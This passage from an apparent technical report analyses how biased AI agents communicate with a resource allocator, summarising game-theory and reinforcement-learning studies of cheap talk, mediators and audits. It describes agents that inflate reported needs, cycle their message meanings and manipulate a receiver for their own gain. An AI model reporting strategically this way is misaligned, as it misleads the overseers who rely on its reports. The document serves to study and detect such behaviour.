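Suppose the agent has two jobs with independent needs and says only which one needs more. The allocator grants 2/3 to that job and 1/3 to the other, the average needs of the larger and smaller job. It would choose these grants anyway, so it doesn't have to commit to them in advance. The loss is 1/18 per job, or 0.056, whatever the bias. This is lower than the best relay achieves for a single job at b = 1/4. With ten jobs ranked the same way, the loss per job falls to 1/66, or 0.015. If the allocator can commit to a budget of 1 for the two jobs and let the agent divide it, the loss is 1/24 per job. This matches the best cap at b = 1/4, and nobody has to estimate b.

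The ranking is reliable only if the jobs arrive together and the agent has the same bias toward each. An agent with a bias of 0.4 extra for one job and 0.1 extra for the other will sometimes rank the first job higher when it needs less. The builder can test for this by giving the agent pairs of jobs with known needs, swapping which job has the larger need, and checking whether the ranking changes to match.

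## When the agents learn from reward

The results so far on strategic agents describe equilibria. Agents trained by reward try messages or actions and repeat the ones that earned reward, rather than working out an equilibrium. They keep adjusting while the other agent may be adjusting too. A builder can't tell from equilibrium theory alone whether such agents will reach an equilibrium, which one, or whether they will stay there after a small mistake.

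Training often treats the other agents as a fixed environment, which is part of the difficulty. Garrido-Merchán points out that this is correct while the others are frozen but not once they all learn at the same time. A project agent may learn that reporting 0.65 gets it 0.65 of the pool, but this stops being true when the allocator starts subtracting 0.25.

The main studies here use Q-learning, a simple method in which each agent keeps a table of estimated rewards for each choice in each situation. After each attempt, the agent moves the estimate for the choice it made a little towards the reward it received. It usually picks the choice with the highest estimate.

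### A learning sender with no bias

*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) pairs a Q-learning sender with a receiver that knows the sender's current strategy and always responds optimally. The state takes one of 21 evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, and the sender has 21 messages. The sender tries random messages often at first and about once in a thousand rounds later on.

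When the bias is zero, agents that start out babbling learn to communicate. Suppose the sender picks messages at random, so the receiver always takes action 0.5. By chance, the sender uses one message slightly more often in state 0.2. The receiver responds to that message with an action slightly below 0.5, which is better for the sender in state 0.2, so the sender uses the message more in that state. In state 0.9, the lower action is slightly worse for the sender, so it uses the message less. The message gradually comes to mean that the state is low.

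Calvano and colleagues proved that if the sender explores little enough, any language it settles on has three properties. States that share a message are adjacent, the middle state has its own message, and neighbouring groups differ in size by at most one state. With 21 states, the least informative language with these properties has groups of 1, 2, 3 and 4 states on each side of the middle. The receiver's loss is then 0.0018, compared with 0.0917 if it learns nothing, so the agents get at least 98% of the possible gain. With more states, the guaranteed share moves closer to 100%.

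The agents got between 98.0% and 99.5% of the gain in 1,000 simulations that started from babbling, and between 98.5% and 99.7% in another 1,000 that started from complete honesty. The senders that started out honest never stayed completely honest, for a reason explained below.

### A biased sender keeps changing its language

Calvano and colleagues proved that no equilibrium of the 21-state game is stable when the bias is above 0.025, as it is in the running example (1/4). An equilibrium normally leaves some messages unused. The sender still tries them occasionally, at random, so the receiver treats them as uninformative and takes an action close to 0.5. That action is best for a sender whose state is about 0.5 − b, so the sender starts using one of these messages in that state, and the equilibrium breaks down. An equilibrium that uses several messages interchangeably is also unstable, because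 small differences between the messages grow.

In simulations at biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the sender's language kept changing in a regular cycle. The highest states shared one or more stable messages. Below them, most states were easy to tell apart, but the messages they used kept moving. At b = 0.1, the cycle goes roughly like this:

1. A sender in state 0.3 wants 0.4, so it learns to use the message that currently means 0.4.
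2. The receiver sees that this message now comes from both 0.3 and 0.4, and lowers its action to about 0.35.
3. A sender in state 0.4 wants 0.5, so it moves to a higher message. States further down climb in the same way.
4. The message that the lowest state used to send now appears only as a random try. The receiver's action after it drifts towards 0.5.
5. A sender in state 0.4 discovers that this abandoned message gets it 0.5, and adopts it.
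6. The receiver works out who is using the message and lowers its action to about 0.4. Lower states then start to copy the message, and the climb begins again.

Calvano and colleagues compare this to an escalator. At any moment, most messages below the cutoff come from very few states, and the receiver knows which ones, so the messages are still informative. At each bias, both agents did considerably better than they would in the best equilibrium.

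This doesn't contradict the b(1 − b)/3 limit, which assumes that the sender always uses the message that is best for it. A learning sender is always slightly behind, because by the time it finds an exaggeration that helps it, the receiver has corrected for it. The best relay barely improves on plain messages at b = 0.1, so a learning sender facing a receiver that adapts quickly probably conveys more than a relay could between two strategic agents.

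A sender that learns will eventually respond to the subtraction method described earlier, but this result suggests that its reports may remain useful if the allocator keeps updating its correction. However, Calvano and colleagues didn't simulate b = 1/4, and a real allocator can only approximate a receiver that always knows the sender's exact strategy.

### Exploration acts as noise

A learning agent has to try messages that don't currently look best, or it will never discover better ones. To the receiver, these tries look like the random replacements in a noisy channel, so it moves its response to every message towards the average.

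Exploration can make even an unbiased sender exaggerate. Suppose the sender reports its state honestly but picks a random message 10% of the time. After the message "0.05", the receiver's best action is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.095. After the message "0", it is 0.05. A sender in state 0.05 therefore gets its ideal action by sending "0". Once it does so regularly, "0" covers two states and becomes less precise. Senders in high states exaggerate upwards in the same way, so the largest groups of states sharing a message form at the two ends of the range. This is why the honest senders in the simulations didn't stay honest. Most of the damage happened early, when exploration was high, and the language often failed to recover as exploration fell.

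Reducing exploration very slowly almost always fixed this when there was no bias, and the sender ended up revealing everything. With a bias, slow reduction eventually made the final cycle worse for the sender. It must also have been worse for the receiver, since the two losses differ only by b² when the receiver responds optimally. A builder who isn't sure whether the project agent is biased may therefore prefer to reduce exploration more quickly.

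A builder who wants to add deliberate noise has to include the exploration that remains after training in the total. On the priority-request channel, an agent that acts at random 5% of the time stays silent half of those times, so exploration already suppresses 2.5% of genuine requests. To reach a total of 10%, the channel should discard 7.7% of the rest. The two kinds of noise aren't fully interchangeable, because exploration also produces some false requests and discarding never does.

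But the 10% target comes from equilibrium theory. Calvano and colleagues didn't test a channel with added noise. If a sender's cycling messages already convey a lot, the noise would probably make them less informative.

### When the receiver learns too

In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) trained both agents with Q-learning. The state took one of six values, and the sender chose from six messages and the receiver from 11 actions. They ran 1,000 simulations of up to 10 million rounds at each of 101 biases between 0 and 0.5.

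Every simulation converged, and most reached an equilibrium. At biases between about 0.1 and 0.3, the agents reached either the most informative equilibrium or the second most informative one. They tended to reach the second when the sender was almost indifferent between the two. Below 0.1, complete honesty was an equilibrium, but the agents reached it only when the bias was close to zero.

| | Calvano and colleagues | Condorelli and Furlan |
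|---|---|---|
| Receiver | Always responds optimally | Learns at the same rate as the sender |
| States | 21 | 6 |
| Exploration | Falls to a low, permanent level | Falls towards zero |
| Result with a bias | Messages keep cycling | Agents settle on an equilibrium |
| Compared with the best equilibrium | Better for both agents | The same or one step worse |

Any of the first three differences could explain why one sender cycles and the other settles. Exploration is a plausible cause, because the cycle continues only if an agent keeps trying abandoned messages. The two studies also reach different conclusions about how much exploration is good. In Condorelli and Furlan's simulations, exploring for longer brought the agents closer to the best equilibrium, even when the sender was biased.

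The small number of states affects how these results apply to b = 1/4. With six states, the sender can credibly distinguish state 0 from the other five at any bias below 0.3. The receiver then takes action 0 or 0.6, and at b = 1/4 a sender in state 0 wants 0.25, which is nearer to 0. This alone would lower the loss from 0.117 to 0.067. When the state can take any value between 0 and 1, state 0 is too rare for this to help, so a test with only a few project sizes can make plain messages look better than they are.

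In one of Condorelli and Furlan's variations, low states were more likely than high ones, and the receiver did worse than if it had ignored the messages, while the sender did better. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation, though they suspect that the receiver sometimes had several equally good actions. The result should worry anyone running a shared compute pool, because most pools probably also have more small projects than large ones. The builder should therefore compare a trained allocator with one that always grants the average need.

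### Which agent should learn faster

Calvano and colleagues' theoretical results also hold when the receiver has to learn, if it learns faster than the sender. They conjecture that a slower receiver would get less information, because the sender would be optimising against the receiver's outdated responses and might overcorrect. The sender's messages could then become more and more extreme until they conveyed nothing.

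A worked example supports the concern. Suppose b = 1/4 and the allocator subtracts the offset it found in its last audit, but the project agent responds by adding another 0.25. Until the next audit, the agent gets exactly what it wants and the allocator's loss is 1/16. If the agent adapts one day after each weekly audit, the allocator's average loss is 6/7 × 1/16, or about 0.054. If the agent instead changes its offset once a week and the allocator corrects for it a day later, the average loss is about 0.009.

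The reported numbers also grow with each round of this contest, until they bunch at the top of the scale and subtracting a correction no longer works. A builder should therefore re-estimate the allocator's correction more often than the project agent trains. This is easy when the correction is a single number, but hard when another company owns the project agent and retrains it without notice.

Changing when the sender receives its reward could remove the contest. Babichenko and colleagues contrast cheap talk with Bayesian persuasion, in which the sender commits to a reporting policy in advance. The Q-learning sender can't learn such a commitment, because the receiver doesn't react to any one experimental message. But a builder who controls the training could freeze each candidate policy and refit the allocator to it before scoring the sender.

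The sender would then do best by revealing everything, which, as explained earlier, is the policy it would commit to in advance if it could. Exaggerating would no longer help, because the refitted allocator would already have corrected for it. The drawbacks are that the allocator must be refitted for every candidate and that the method fails if the sender later learns from rewards in live use.

### Earlier experiments with competing agents

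Early experiments suggested that selfish agents couldn't learn to talk. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), two neural networks divided peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each network was given its own values for the items but not the other's. They could exchange strings of symbols that had no meaning at the start. Selfish agents achieved 75% of the best possible joint reward with these messages and 77% without them. Agents that shared their rewards achieved 99% with messages and 95% without.

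Cao and colleagues concluded that language needs cooperation to emerge, and cited Crawford and Sobel's theory in support. But that theory rules out informative messages only when the sender's and receiver's interests differ widely, and it models a different game from a negotiation over hidden values.

*Emergent Communication under Competition* (Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues, 2021) used a game like Crawford and Sobel's model, but with the states on a circle and an adjustable degree of conflict between the agents' interests. Neural networks trained with standard methods learned to communicate when their interests partly conflicted, and they communicated less as the conflict grew. Their strategies generally did not settle, much like those of the later Q-learning sender. Noukhovitch and colleagues also re-examined the negotiation experiment and found that one of its agents had learned not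 to communicate.

They distinguish communication, which helps both agents, from manipulation, which helps the sender at the receiver's expense. A builder can't tell which is happening from the amount of information in the messages, so the test also has to measure the allocator's loss.

Agents can also fail to communicate when their interests don't conflict. Bhatt and Buro (2021), in *Inference-Based Deterministic Messaging For Multi-Agent Communication*, trained pairs of agents that received identical rewards. In a game with three states, independent Q-learners often settled on a code that led the receiver to choose an inferior action in one state. Senders that chose the message most likely to identify their state found the best code in nearly every run. If a trained project agent is uninformative, the builder can check whether bias is the cause by repeating the training with the bias set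 to zero. If the agent is still uninformative, the training method is at fault, and a relay won't fix it.

### Training the relay

The linear program described earlier gives exact truthfulness and obedience conditions for a relay, but the builder has to know the losses and the likely states to use it. A builder who doesn't know these may want to train the relay along with the agents instead.

If a relay were rewarded only for the allocator's accuracy and the project agent started out honest, the relay would learn to pass on every report unchanged. The agent would then learn to inflate its reports, and the relay would have to start learning again. The builder can't count on truthful reports unless the training imposes truthfulness.

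*Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) imposes related conditions on a mediator that acts on behalf of any agent that agrees to this. The mediator doesn't take reports or make recommendations, so conditions on truthful reporting and obedience don't apply. Instead, an agent that joins should do at least as well as it would outside, and an agent that stays out shouldn't do better than if it had joined. Penalties in the mediator's training objective grow while a condition is violated and shrink once it is satisfied, so the mediator meets the conditions only approximately.

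These penalties made a large difference in a game where each agent chooses whether to contribute to a shared fund. The scores below are average rewards, where 1 is the best possible.

| Agents | No mediator | Mediator without the conditions | Mediator with the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.005 | 0.83 |
| 25 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.82 |

Three agents' contributions are doubled and shared equally among them. If two agents join and the mediator always contributes for them, the third gets 4/3 by staying out and 1 by joining. The best mediator therefore contributes with probability 0.75 when only two have joined, which lowers the outsider's reward to 1, the same as for joining. Like the compute relay, the mediator has to randomise to remove an agent's reason to cheat.

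The trained mediator contributed with probability 0.774, which is slightly too generous. The outsider's reward was still about 1.03, so staying out gave a slightly higher reward than joining. A trained compute relay could make a similar mistake. If it learned to add 8% noise instead of 10% at b = 1/4, a low recommendation would correspond to an average need of 0.226, and the allocator would do slightly better by granting 0.226 instead of the recommended 0.25.

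Ivanov and colleagues left mediators that only make recommendations to future work. Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, study a mediator that makes recommendations without knowing the agents' payoffs. It learns the payoffs from outcomes while steering the agents towards the equilibrium it prefers. It also pays the agents, so their obedience doesn't depend on the recommendations alone.

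The average payment per round is guaranteed to shrink, but slowly. After T rounds it is at most proportional to T^(−1/8), ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving this limit takes 256 times as many rounds. Halving the limit on how far the outcome falls short of the mediator's best takes 16 times as many. The linear program is far simpler for a single allocation decision with known losses.

Requiring agents to report truthfully and follow the relay's recommendations doesn't rule out any equilibrium outcome. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (2026) sets out the standard argument, the revelation principle. If some relay produces an outcome in equilibrium, another relay can produce the same outcome with agents that do both. The agents still have to learn this behavior. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sensibly trains the agents and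 the mediator in turn, so each learns while the others stay fixed. In that study, training them all at once usually led to similar results.

After training, the builder can freeze the relay, estimate its recommendation probabilities for each report, and check whether they satisfy the linear program's inequalities. Any violated inequality shows which false report or disobedient action would benefit an agent. The builder can correct the rule before the agents discover the weakness.

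### What to measure after each retraining

Retraining can change the bias, how the sender expresses it and how the receiver interprets it. The builder should first compare the two agents' preferred grants again, then audit the sender's offset, slope and number of intervals. If the bias has changed but the offset hasn't, the sender's reports have not yet adjusted to the new bias.

One audit isn't enough if the language may be cycling. The builder should save several versions from the last stage of training and fit a separate decoder to each. Suppose the offset is 0.1 in one version and 0.3 in another. Separate decoders would recover the need exactly, but a single decoder fitted to both versions would subtract 0.2 and have a loss of 0.01, which would make the language look imprecise when it is only changing.

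The allocator in live use has a similar problem, so the builder should also run each new sender with the old allocator and measure the loss. Subtracting the loss after refitting the allocator gives the extra loss caused by updating it late. If this is large, updating more often may help more than a new protocol. The builder should also measure how often the sender still picks messages at random under the settings planned for live use, and repeat the relay or channel tests with the new pair.

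### Whether reward makes language models vague

None of the experiments in this section trained a language model on reward from a cheap talk game. The models audited earlier, which had no such training, revealed far more than any equilibrium allows, and it is unclear whether training on reward would change this. Condorelli and Furlan pose the open question of whether learning agents that use natural language would convey more or less information.

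Calvano and colleagues give one reason to expect words to keep their ordinary meanings. They tried versions in which some receivers took messages literally, or in which departing from the literal meaning carried a small penalty. The same patterns appeared, and the sender settled on the natural vocabulary. A project agent that starts with English numbers might therefore keep using them roughly as people do, even while inflating them.

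A direct test could start with an audited model at b = 1/10 and reward it according to how close the grant is to its target. The receiver has to keep learning during the test, because a receiver that takes every number at face value gives the model no reason to be vague. Ideally, the receiver would learn slowly in one version of the test and quickly in another.

Strategic vagueness would then appear as a fall in the number of distinct intervals towards two and in the regression slope towards 0.63. A growing offset with a slope near 1 would indicate inflation instead. The same training with zero bias would serve as a control. If the number of intervals also falls there, the training has damaged the model's reporting and the fall is not strategic.
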